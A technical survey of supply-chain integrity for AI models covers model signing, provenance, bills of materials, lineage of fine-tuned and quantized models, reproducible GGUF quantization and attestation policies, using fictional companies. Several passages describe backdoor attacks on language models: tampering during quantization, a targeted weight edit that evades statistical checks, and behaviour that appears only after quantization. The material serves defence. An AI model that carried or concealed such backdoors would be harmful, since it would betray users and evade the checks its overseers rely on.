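After publishing the paper, CoSAI's members began work on a more detailed set of levels. OpenSSF reported in early 2026 that the new version would extend SLSA's levels to machine learning, across both the source and build tracks, and would allow for later links with AI bills of materials. This fits the original aim of the group behind the paper, which CoSAI describes as extending SLSA provenance to AI models. The new version could supply the missing criteria, because SLSA defines requirements for each level.

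The new version was still unpublished in mid-2026. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed *AIMM: Artifact Integrity Maturity Model for AI/ML Supply Chain Trust and Provenance* as "coming soon". This appears to be the same project, judging by the title and the group responsible. The only paper on signing in the review's list of published research was still the one from September 2025.

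The file format was unfinished too. Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that the developers had first proposed a file with one signature on each line, but somebody could delete a line, and some tools would not understand every predicate. The developers were still discussing what to use instead, and Maruseac said that version 2 of OMS could not be released until they had implemented a single format for all the attestations.

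## Tying a derived model to its parents, 2025 and 2026

Level 2 calls for verifiable links between a model and its parents. A parent's signature cannot provide these links, because adapting a model nearly always produces new weight files. Fine-tuning and quantization change the weights, merging combines the weights of several models, and distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The new files have new digests, so if Calder checked its fine-tuned model against Fenwick's signature, verification would fail just as it would after tampering.

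A file's digest stays the same if Calder doesn't change the file, so `tokenizer.json` may still appear as `91d3...` in Calder's manifest. That shows only that Calder used Fenwick's tokenizer, which anybody could pair with unrelated weights. Somebody therefore has to state which parent a model came from and sign the statement. The designers of these formats disagree about which document should contain that statement.

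### Where to record a parent

CoSAI wants producers to sign every derived model. It describes a new signature after fine-tuning or distillation as "extending the lineage" and calls the result signature chaining, but does not define a format. On the simplest reading, Calder's signed statement would include the root digest of Fenwick's model, `7d52...`. CoSAI says producers can add fields, such as a model card, to an OMS statement.

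Under an opposing proposal within the model-signing project, Calder would verify Fenwick's signature before training starts, but Calder's signature would cover only Calder's files. The parent would go in the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software that went into a model.

The case for separate documents is mainly practical. As ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, people can then add attestations after release, such as security scan results, without invalidating the model's signature. ralphbean also opposes putting information in the OMS statement when a separate attestation could hold it better, which conflicts with CoSAI's suggestion about model cards. The drawback is that the model's signature does not show whether an attestation has been deleted, so consumers need a policy to catch deletions.

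Both main inventory formats can record a model's parents. In SPDX, Calder would give its model a `DESCENDANT_OF` relationship to Fenwick's, and `ANCESTOR_OF` expresses the same link in the other direction. In CycloneDX, Calder would list Fenwick's model under `ancestors` in the `pedigree` field of its own model's component entry. A name in one of these fields is weak evidence unless the entry also includes the parent's digest and somebody signs the inventory. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can change the checksums in them.

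Others would list the parent in the SLSA provenance for the training run. The release candidate for SLSA version 1 treats everything a build fetches as a dependency and provides the `resolvedDependencies` field for listing it. The model-signing proposal favors the bill of materials because provenance describes only one build, not the earlier builds behind it. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* gives this some support, since it describes the list of dependencies as only "best-effort" and inventories as more detailed.

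Provenance is harder to falsify than an inventory, an advantage the proposal does not address. The build platform generates provenance, whereas an inventory may depend on what Calder's staff choose to enter. At Build L3, an employee who wanted to hide a parent could not simply edit the provenance, although it could be incomplete if the platform missed an input. Calder still has good reason to record the parent's digest in both places, because the inventory is easier to search.

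### Calder's fine-tuned model

Suppose Calder verifies Fenwick's signature, fine-tunes the model on its customer-service conversations and saves the result in a folder called `calder-support`. With independent signatures, the main fields would look like this:

```
OMS signature, signed by Calder
  subject:  calder-support                sha256: a6f3...
  files:    two weight files and tokenizer.json

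AI bill of materials (SPDX), signed by Calder
  calder-support    DESCENDANT_OF    fenwick-base
  fenwick-base                            sha256: 7d52...

SLSA provenance, signed by the training platform
  subject:  calder-support                sha256: a6f3...
  externalParameters:   fine-tuning settings
  resolvedDependencies:
    fenwick-base                          sha256: 7d52...
    support-conversations                 sha256: 58be...
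```

A customer first verifies Calder's signature and confirms that the files produce `a6f3...`. The customer then finds the provenance for that digest, reads the parent's digest, `7d52...`, and looks for a signature from Fenwick with that digest as its subject. The customer doesn't need to download Fenwick's weights, because the signature file contains the root digest, but Calder and Fenwick must use the same hashing settings.

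The customer now knows that Fenwick released a model with that digest and that Calder's platform lists it as an input. SLSA's build levels are not transitive, so Calder's training run could meet Build L3 even if Fenwick had no provenance at all for its own training. The customer therefore has to check each generation separately. According to SLSA, deploying other security controls at Google showed that a transitive rule would force everyone to start at the beginning of the supply chain and would block progress further down.

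A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only alongside the base model. C2PA treats the base model and the fine-tuning data as *ingredients* of the adapter, as it does for an ordinary fine-tuned model, but anyone running the adapter also needs the base model's files and has to verify them along with the adapter. The record for a merged model needs an entry for each parent.

A distilled model is harder to tie to its teacher if the teacher is available only through an online service. The student's developer never receives the teacher's files, so has no digest of them to record. The developer could hash the teacher's saved answers as a dataset, but others would have to trust the developer about which version of the teacher produced them.

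### When a parent is unsigned or withdrawn

Strict chaining, in which a child passes verification only if its parent does, would prevent Calder from releasing a valid model based on an unsigned parent. A problem with Fenwick's certificate would also cause every descendant to fail, even if its files were unchanged. With independent signatures, Calder's model still passes verification, but its provenance can be traced only as far as the parent's digest. Although CoSAI refers to chaining, its demand for fallbacks that preserve partial verification fits independent signatures better.

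SLSA's draft dependency track offers a way to record exactly where the trail ends. The system that brings an outside file into a company would issue a signed *ingestion record*, and SLSA recommends that build provenance refer to this record by digest. For Fenwick's model, it might contain:

```
subject:               fenwick-base       sha256: 7d52...
upstream:              public hub, fenwick-base, version 1
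integrity:             verified
publisherSignature:    verified, release@fenwick.example
upstreamAttestations:  unavailable
```

The last line means that Fenwick published no provenance. SLSA's description of the format distinguishes this from a check that Calder never attempted. If Fenwick had not signed the model either, `publisherSignature` would be "unavailable" too, and Calder's customers could decide whether to accept that. A company can reach the track's highest level with such gaps, because the levels measure how trustworthy the record is, not how well the supplier behaved. The draft is about software that goes into a build, but its definition of a dependency, a blob with a digest that a builder can take in, would also fit a model's files. A profile for models would make the intention clearer.

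At its third level, the SLSA draft requires a company to verify any attestations its suppliers publish and record the result, though it still does not require suppliers to publish any. The earlier objection that SLSA leaves dependency verification to a future version is therefore out of date.

If Fenwick deletes its model from the hub, Calder's signature and records remain valid, but customers may have nothing to compare with `7d52...`. Calder can prevent this by keeping a copy of Fenwick's signature file, which is tiny compared with the weights. Customers could then confirm that Fenwick signed that digest, but they couldn't examine the model.

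Withdrawing a model for safety reasons is harder. Suppose Fenwick discovers that its training data was poisoned and tells users to stop using the model. Calder's signature remains valid because the files it signed have not changed. Calder's records point back to Fenwick, but Fenwick has no list of the models derived from its own. Somebody would have to collect inventories and provenance from many companies, search them for `7d52...`, and then search again for models derived from those models. The search would miss any model whose maker never recorded its parent.

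C2PA also suggests recording intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Each checkpoint would list the previous one and the training data as ingredients. If the poisoned data entered late in training, Fenwick could tell which releases came from earlier checkpoints and might be unaffected.

### Why signing a quantized file does not show that it is faithful

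Calder next makes a 4-bit version for customers with cheaper hardware. Calder uses llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, and its file format, GGUF, which can hold the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. Calder converts the fine-tuned model to a 16-bit GGUF file, then quantizes that file with the Q4_K_M preset. The result is `calder-support-Q4_K_M.gguf`, with the digest `c19d...`.

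Calder's signature on this file proves that Calder published it, but not that the file is an honest quantization of `calder-support`. An intruder on Calder's quantization server could insert a back door during quantization, and Calder would sign the result as usual. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, make the same point about third parties, who produce many of the quantized models that people download. An honest quantizer and a dishonest one can both produce valid signatures, even if the dishonest one's file contains a back door, and no signature connects either file to the original developer's.

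Some developers quantize their own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated pipeline that converts, tests and publishes quantized versions of the company's Granite models. Users then have to trust only IBM, but they still couldn't detect a fault inside the pipeline from IBM's signature.

Quantization does have one property that fine-tuning on private data lacks, which is that an outsider may be able to repeat it. If somebody quantizes the same source in the same way and gets the same digest, the published file is faithful. Liu and Tsai write the process as a function:

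*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

*Q* is the quantized file and *W* the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* says which number format to use for each tensor. *C* is the importance matrix, a set of statistics that shows which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. *M* covers the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, and *E* is the environment, including the software release, compiler and type of processor. Liu and Tsai want the quantizer to sign a manifest of all these inputs. Calder's might look like this:

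```
Q   calder-support-Q4_K_M.gguf            sha256: c19d...
W   calder-support-f16.gguf               sha256: b04e...
θ   the format of every tensor (Q4_K, Q6_K, F32, ...)
C   importance matrix                     sha256: 3fa8...
M   tokenizer, chat template, metadata    sha256: 66c1...
E   llama.cpp release, compiler and flags, processor type
```

Calder should also record that it converted `b04e...` from the signed folder, `a6f3...`. Otherwise the manifest would link the 4-bit file to the 16-bit one but not to the model that Calder signed.

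### What 198 popular repositories recorded

To find out how many published models an outsider could check, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. They excluded two that had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and read its header and the repository's file list. A repository passed if an outsider could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and the repository recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment.

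None of the 198 passed. This was almost inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release or the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards stated the release, 18 of them based on two publishers' standard templates, but they found none that named the compiler, the processor used for quantization or the relevant arithmetic setting.

The source material was much easier to find. For 148 repositories, or 75 per cent, an outsider could retrieve full-precision weights and any importance matrix on record. That figure overstates availability for fine-tuned models, because it counts public weights in the declared base model's repository, which are the parent's weights. If Calder published only its 4-bit file, Fenwick's public weights would count as Calder's source, although nobody could rebuild the file from them. When Liu and Tsai required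 the repository itself to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the count fell to 111.

Someone may still be able to rebuild the files when this test gives a zero. A verifier can try likely environments until one produces a match, and Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files they scored. They did not try the rest, so the total number that can be rebuilt this way is unknown.

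### Rebuilding the files

Liu and Tsai tested four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contained a full-precision file, an importance matrix, and 4-bit (Q4_K_M) and 8-bit (Q8_0) versions, which gave eight files to rebuild. They compared digests of the tensors rather than whole files because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's local file path into the metadata.

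They reproduced one of eight files using only the inputs named on the model cards. They then supplied two settings the cards omitted, the exact recipe and whether the compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition. The table shows the results on x86 and arm64, the two processor types they tested.

| Published file | Card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
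| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 8-bit | No | Match | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 8-bit | No | Match | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | Match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | No | No | No |

That makes seven matches on x86 and five on arm64. The recipe mattered because "Q4_K_M" on a model card did not fully describe how the publisher had quantized the model. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors at full 32-bit precision and stored others at five, six or eight bits. The published file's header lists these choices, so a verifier can recover them. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 published versions of the smallest model on x86 once they had the recipes, and none without them. A Granite model from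 the same publisher also matched on x86 after they supplied its recipe.

The two small differences on arm64 came from blocks that contain only zeros, which the two processors encode with different bytes of equal numerical value. Liu and Tsai did fail to reproduce the 7B model's 4-bit file. The best of the six configurations they tried reproduced only 170 of its 339 tensors. The older llama.cpp release used to make the file tailored the program to the processor that compiled it, and the publisher's processor is unknown.

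They could not recompute the importance matrix either. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, they used the sample text linked from the card and the stated software release, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006 per cent, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to share the exact matrix and record its digest, not just name the sample text.

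### The compiler setting that removes most differences

GGUF's 4-bit formats store weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight is roughly the scale multiplied by a short integer code. The program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a tiny change in the arithmetic can make it choose a different scale and alter many codes.

The tiny change comes from calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors can do this in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, if 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.13 is calculated to two significant figures, rounding twice gives 1.4 + 0.13 = 1.53, which becomes 1.5. Rounding once gives 1.43 + 0.13 = 1.56, which becomes 1.6. In the recent llama.cpp release that Liu and Tsai tested, the ordinary arm64 build combined the operations and the x86 build did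 not.

The compiler flag `-ffp-contract=off` keeps the operations separate. In tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, ordinary builds on the two processors produced different files for three of four formats. With the flag, the files from both processors were identical for all four. An independent project, ggufpacker, had already traced the cause and proposed the fix to llama.cpp.

The flag appears to have little effect on how well the model predicts text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750 for the one model and format tested, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the flag was not the default in llama.cpp. Even if it becomes the default, publishers will need to record the flag and the software release, and sometimes the processor because of the zero blocks.

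### What rebuilding cannot catch

Liu and Tsai found that when honest builds can differ, it is unsafe for a verifier to accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Honest builds of the 1.5-billion-weight model changed about 0.2 per cent of the weights, usually by much less than tampering with the stored codes would. But if a verifier had to allow for the variation across all the environments they measured, an attacker could make about two million scattered changes without exceeding the normal range.

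A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the edits, which only an exact match can rule out. The technique worked on two of three prompts.

Checking a random sample of the file is not much better. If a file has *N* blocks, an attacker alters *m* of them, and a verifier rebuilds *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is:

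*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks were altered, the verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered block. If only one were altered, the same chance would require rebuilding 95 per cent of the model.

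Exact rebuilding assumes that the full-precision model is trustworthy. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on GGUF in which harmful behaviour stays hidden at full precision and appears only after quantization. The attacker quantizes the model correctly, so a rebuild would match. A rebuild would also match if a publisher chose a harmful importance matrix and recorded its digest accurately.

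Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp on ordinary processors, with models from three families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Granite). They did not test GPTQ or AWQ, which usually run on GPUs, and suggest that such methods may need signed statements from secure hardware instead. They reproduced the earlier conversion to 16 bits for only one model. Their method also does not cover fine-tuning. To check that step by repeating it, a customer would need Calder's private conversations and would have to reproduce an entire training run, so the customer would still have to take the link from `a6f3...` to `7d52...` on trust.

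Most users would not rebuild a model themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders do it and publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder could then expose a false claim, as long as the environment produces a single correct answer and users check the log.

### The proposal for a full chain of attestations

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of records that starts with a signed record of the training data, continues through the model's weights, an optional quantization step and deployment, and ends with a signature on every response the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor can trace a single response back to the data. Sharif submitted the first version of this individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, in March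 2026 and a second in August.

The March version handles a model trained from scratch better than it handles Calder's. Its introduction mentions fine-tuning, but the weights record has a field for training data and none for a parent model. Each record refers to one predecessor, so a merged model with two parents would not fit. Quantization is the only optional step, and the draft offers no way to continue a chain when an earlier record is missing. The draft explains how to revoke a stolen response-signing key, but not how to withdraw a parent model.

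For quantization, the record includes the digests of the source and quantized weights, the source's signature, the method, and the quantization tool's name and digest. This ties Calder's claim to two particular sets of weights. But the full audit procedure goes straight from the deployment record to the record of the original weights, without checking the quantization record between them.

Liu and Tsai, who cite the August version, object that it does not require the importance matrix. They also say that a digest identifies the quantization program but does not give someone on another type of processor enough information to build an equivalent one. They make similar criticisms of CycloneDX. They note that SLSA provenance already has general fields that could hold both pieces of information, so it mainly needs rules that make them compulsory for quantized models.

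Sharif's record also lists the error that quantization introduced in each layer, and verifiers are supposed to reject unusually large errors. This check could catch crude tampering, but Liu and Tsai's edit to a single word shows how a small, well-placed change might pass. The quantizer also supplies the error figures itself. To confirm them, a verifier would need both sets of weights. A verifier who also had the recipe, importance matrix and build settings could repeat the quantization and compare the tensors exactly.

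## Signed statements about training and evaluation, and the policies that check them, 2025 and 2026

At level 3, software checks signed claims about a model against a verification policy before allowing the model to run. The company using the model writes the policy, which lists the identities it trusts and the claims a model must carry. The model's producer signs some of the claims, and other parties, such as testing companies, sign the rest. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against the policy first, then the model's files, and then any further claims.

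A signed statement passes the same cryptographic check whether a machine recorded the fact as it happened or a person simply asserted it, so the signature doesn't show how the signer came to know it.

### Four attestations for Calder's model

Marlow, a fictional bank, wants to use `calder-support`, the model Calder fine-tuned from Fenwick's. Marlow gathers four attestations, each with the model's root digest, `a6f3...`, as its subject. One comes from Northgate, a fictional testing company.

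| Attestation | Signer | What the predicate holds | Observed or asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | The training platform | The platform's identity, the fine-tuning settings, and the digests of the base model and dataset | The platform observes which files it loads, but Calder supplies their names |
| AI bill of materials | Calder | Models, datasets and software, with versions, suppliers and licences | Calder asserts most of it |
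| Test result | Northgate | The benchmark and its digest, the testing program, and a score of 74 | A program calculates the score, but Northgate asserts that it ran the test properly |
| Scan result | Marlow's security team | The scanner and its version, the date, and any findings | The scanner observes the files |

Even the provenance includes unverified claims. The platform did load a file with the digest `58be...`, but it can't check whether the file contains customer-service conversations or whether the customers agreed to their use here.

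Marlow can repeat Northgate's test if it has the same benchmark, so the predicate should include the benchmark's digest. Marlow can also repeat the scan, and should as scanners improve. A file scan can find code hidden in a pickle file but can't rule out a back door in the weights.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a way to stop evidence from counting for more than it shows. The paper is about AI agents that do engineering work, but the rule applies to any attestation *e*:

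TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

The first term on the right covers the claims in the evidence, and the second covers the claims its source can establish. If a scan report contained both "no malicious code found" and "approved for customers", only the first claim could count, because a scanner has no authority to approve a model. Likewise, listing a system's parts in a bill of materials doesn't prove that the system meets a requirement. Koch has tested the rules on prepared scenarios but not in production.

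### A policy applied to two models

Marlow might write its policy like this:

```
root = root digest of the model's folder

need(type, signer):
    find the newest attestation of this type about root
    with a valid signature from this signer
    if there is none: BLOCK

BLOCK unless all of these hold:
    1. release@calder.example signed root, and every file matches
    2. the folder contains no pickle files
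    3. p = need(provenance, platform@cloud.example)
       p gives a digest for every input
    4. b = need(bill of materials, release@calder.example)
       b lists no banned dataset
    5. t = need(test result, evals@northgate.example)
       t.benchmark = support-questions and t.score >= 65
    6. s = need(scan result, security@marlow.example)
       s is under 30 days old and has no findings

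otherwise ALLOW
```

Calder offers Marlow both the fine-tuned model and a 4-bit version that runs on cheaper hardware. The folder with the 4-bit file has its own root digest (`d84c...`), signature, provenance, bill of materials and scan, but Calder sends the test result for the original model.

| Rule | `calder-support` (`a6f3...`) | 4-bit version (`d84c...`) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature and files | Pass | Pass |
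| 2. No pickle files | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Provenance | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Bill of materials | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Test result | Pass: 74 | **Fail**: the result is about `a6f3...` |
| 6. Scan result | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

The 4-bit version may well be just as good, but Marlow has no evidence either way. Northgate can supply some by repeating the test on that version. Marlow could instead let a model inherit its parent's score, but then a model would keep that score even if somebody had added a back door during quantization.

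Companies that use Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, can enforce rules like these with an *admission controller*, a program that accepts or refuses each item before it starts. Koch discusses two, Gatekeeper and Kyverno, and Sigstore documents its own, Policy Controller. All three were built for containers, so Marlow would probably have to package the model as a container or write its own check.

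### A release gate with three outcomes

Marlow's policy can only allow or block a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can also quarantine it. A company would put every outside model, dataset or software package through the gate before using it for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks for two sets of claims.

| Set | Claims | Format |
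|---|---|---|
| Training | Datasets and how the producer sampled them; training code; software dependencies; settings; type of processor; times, logs and output digests | in-toto statements signed through Sigstore |
| Release | Name and digest; safe file formats; any code that comes with the model; scan results; basic test results; permissions the model needs | A CycloneDX bill of materials with scan reports and signatures attached |

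Some of the training claims, including the settings and processor details, appear only as hashes. The producer can therefore keep the values private while committing to them, and an auditor can check them later. A policy can't test the values until the producer reveals them.

The gate checks file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files. Tan and colleagues don't assume that most models will have trustworthy provenance. If there is too little evidence, the gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. For example, it would probably quarantine Calder's 4-bit version, because its test result is missing rather than bad.

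In their worked example, a team downloads a model and tokenizer from a public hub. The model is unsigned and uses a format that can run code when it loads. The gate scans the embedded scripts and quarantines the model. The team must then repackage it in a safe format or obtain a signature. A company with suitable tools can also load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment. If the model starts unexpected programs or tries to contact outside servers, the gate blocks it.

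This is more specific than CoSAI's advice on suppliers at lower levels. It could also create a lot of work, because few public models come with signed provenance and somebody has to review every quarantined model.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* reports no measurements yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless models is just as important.

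### What hardware attestation adds to a claim

When Calder signs a statement about its training run, Marlow has to trust Calder and the cloud company that operates the servers. Hardware attestation reduces how much Marlow has to trust them. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates from other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own. Intel's TDX, for instance, isolates a whole virtual machine.

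When a program starts in a TEE, the hardware hashes the code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The program can also create a signing key inside the TEE. If Calder's training record is signed with such a key, Marlow can confirm that a particular program produced it in isolation. An administrator at the cloud company couldn't alter the run or forge the record without defeating the hardware.

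The hardware doesn't check whether the program is any good, so somebody still has to read the training code and decide whether to accept its digest. Marlow also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

The same method can strengthen the evidence for test results. If Northgate ran its benchmark in a TEE, the hardware could show that a known testing program had produced the score from a model with the digest `a6f3...`. Laminator, a research system, already uses TEEs to sign statements about a model's properties.

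### How Atlas records a training run

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a project at Intel Labs, is the most complete design of this kind. It covers a model from data preparation to deployment. Its threat model includes attacks by cloud companies, model hubs and even the model's producer, but assumes that the hardware, the operators of its log and the people who check the records can be trusted.

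If Calder fine-tuned its model under Atlas, a program called the attestation client would run alongside the job:

1. The client hashes Fenwick's model and Calder's dataset and asks a verification service to check them.
2. The fine-tuning code runs in a TEE while the client records the settings and changes to the weights.
3. The client hashes the finished model and signs a record of the run with a key made in the TEE. The record includes the hash of the attestation for each input that passed verification, which links the model to its parents.
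4. The client sends the record to a transparency log.

The log also holds *golden values*, the known-good digests of models, datasets and the cloud company's software. Like Sigstore's log, it uses a tree of hashes. Atlas can keep a separate tree for each stage and put the root of the earlier tree into the later one, so a verifier doesn't need to search a single tree containing the whole history.

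The verification service first checks the signatures and compares the digests with the golden values. It then examines the TEE's evidence about how the job ran. Finally, it follows the links to earlier models and datasets, going as far back as the consumer's policy specifies.

Because the client hashes every input, Calder couldn't leave out a dataset that the job had loaded, whereas it could leave one out of a bill of materials written by hand. It could still merge a banned dataset into `support-conversations` before the job began, and Atlas would record only the merged file. The golden values are another weak point, because Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operators keep them accurate, and no hardware can check that.

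The prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning jobs, and writes its records in C2PA's format. Existing C2PA tools supported models poorly, so the team wrote about 2,300 lines of code to create and check the records. They also extended Rekor, Sigstore's log, to accept only records with valid signatures and TEE measurements. For convenience, they put the verification service in the same component as the attestation client, so the prototype doesn't test the independent verification that the design requires.

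### What the hardware costs

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas made training take less than 8 per cent longer in every test, and most of the extra time went to generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model. Caching earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimized version of Atlas.

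They call these results preliminary and don't report the running times used to calculate the percentages. They also cite a study by Chrapek and colleagues in which TEEs added less than 10 per cent overhead to running models such as Llama 2.

Neither figure establishes the overhead for a large model. Most large-scale training happens on GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that hardware attestation for GPUs is still a problem. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU but doesn't yet provide comparable evidence about the work on the GPU itself. Training across many machines would require their TEEs to verify one another, which the team leaves for future work. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

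The software isn't ready for Calder to rely on. *Atlas CLI*, Intel Labs' documentation for its command-line tool, describes the code as unstable and not intended for production. The tool supports TDX only on certain Google Cloud machines. OpenSSF started two groups that could fill some of the gaps. One aims to extend Atlas and connect it to OMS, and the other, a collaboration between Intel and Purdue University, works on checking model integrity with GPUs.

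### Too many attestation files

Each step in a model's life can add another attestation, but an OMS signature file can hold only one predicate. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean on the model-signing project's site, gives the example of a model that starts with a weight file and a configuration file. Its producer adds a signature, SLSA provenance and a bill of materials. The hub signs what it received, although Hugging Face doesn't yet offer this. A company's security team adds its own signature and a summary of its checks, the company's internal registry signs the model again, and its quality team adds a test result. By the time the model is in use, its two original files are accompanied by eight files of signatures and attestations.

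The proposal would put all eight in a single JSONL file, a text file with one JSON record per line. Each party would add its own signed line without changing the others.

Nothing protects the file as a whole. The in-toto *Bundle layer specification*, which describes the same kind of file for ordinary software, warns that an attacker might delete valid attestations, restore obsolete ones or insert irrelevant ones without detection. Keeping attestations in separate files does not solve this, because an attacker can delete those just as easily.

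As a safeguard, ralphbean recommends a policy that requires particular attestations. Such a policy catches some deletions. For example, if an intruder deleted Northgate's line, rule 5 would fail and Marlow would block the model.

This safeguard protects only evidence in a model's favour. Suppose Marlow's scanner finds nothing on Monday, then finds malicious code on Friday after an update. The security team signs both results. If an intruder deletes Friday's line, Monday's clean result still satisfies rule 6 because it is less than 30 days old, and Marlow allows the model.

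in-toto's answer is the *monotonic principle*, under which removing an attestation must never turn a refusal into an approval. Rule 6 breaks this principle because it depends on seeing the newest result. Koch's approach runs into the same difficulty, because it lets one failed check override any number of passes, and somebody has to deliver the failed check. Marlow could shorten the 30-day limit, but a safer remedy is to get scan results directly from its security team, so that nobody who handles the model's files can hide one.

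Signing the whole file would reveal deletions but would also prevent legitimate ones. In the in-toto example, a company removes an attestation containing its internal build logs before it publishes the rest, and ralphbean's security team may drop attestations it no longer needs. If the producer's signature covered all the attestations, deleting any of them would invalidate it.

The team's summary of its checks, a *verification summary attestation*, could also reduce the clutter if Marlow's other departments relied on it. SLSA publishes a recommended but optional format for it.

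### Where version 2 of OMS stands

Version 2 of OMS still had no agreed file format in July 2026, and an attempt to write the code had stalled that spring. In December 2025, Ralph Bean of Red Hat had submitted *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, which added each new signature to the file `claims.jsonl`. To stay compatible with existing software, the code treated the last line as the signature to verify. This conflicts with in-toto's rule that the order of the lines must not matter, and a scan result on the last line could have caused a sound model to fail verification.

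Maruseac said in March 2026 that he wanted the change in the next release if it worked with older and newer versions. Bean closed the submission on 9 April and moved the work to a related one. A companion change, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025), would have left attestation files out of the model's manifest. The developers put it on hold on 8 April until Maruseac could propose a general approach to excluding files.

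Some tools may still be unable to interpret every predicate, an obstacle Maruseac described to OpenSSF. Software that follows in-toto should ignore lines it doesn't recognise, which is safe if the policy separately requires the attestations that matter.

Version 2 will have to accept today's signatures, whatever format the developers choose. Maruseac also wants to sign the instruction files that AI agents use, such as `AGENTS.md`. Signing them would mostly require new predicates. He expected a smaller release, version 1.2, "soon".

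### What belongs in an AI bill of materials

Governments have taken more interest in AI bills of materials than in the other attestations. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, with the European Commission, published guidelines on what the bills should contain. Italy and Germany led the work, according to G7 (2026). The guidelines sort the information into seven groups, which TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists as the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, performance, and metadata about the document itself.

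This information is meant to supplement an ordinary software bill of materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The drafters considered including a field to record how autonomously a system acts but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) find the guidelines useful but too loose. The G7 lists 48 fields as "minimum elements" but says they aren't mandatory, so a buyer can't treat them as a minimum. The French agency ANSSI adds to the confusion by calling them "minimum requirements" on its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could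 fill them in very differently.

The memo compares the guidelines with a US list from 2021 that set a clear baseline for ordinary software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* has since replaced that list with an international one. For AI, Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with fields that suppliers could fill in consistently now.

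| Subject | Fields to start with | Fields that need more work |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version, identifiers, digest, licence, supplier, original maker, parent models, documentation | The model's role in the system |
| Datasets | Name, version or date, location, digest, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, documentation | Original sources, parent datasets, country of origin, processing history |

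Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the dataset fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record such gaps explicitly as "known unknowns". Rule 4 of Marlow's policy requires that the bill list no banned dataset, so a bill that lists no datasets at all would pass. To fix this flaw, Marlow should decide separately whether to accept unknown training data. Koch describes an existing tool that helps by marking each entry in a bill as declared, inferred or unresolved.

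### Supply and demand

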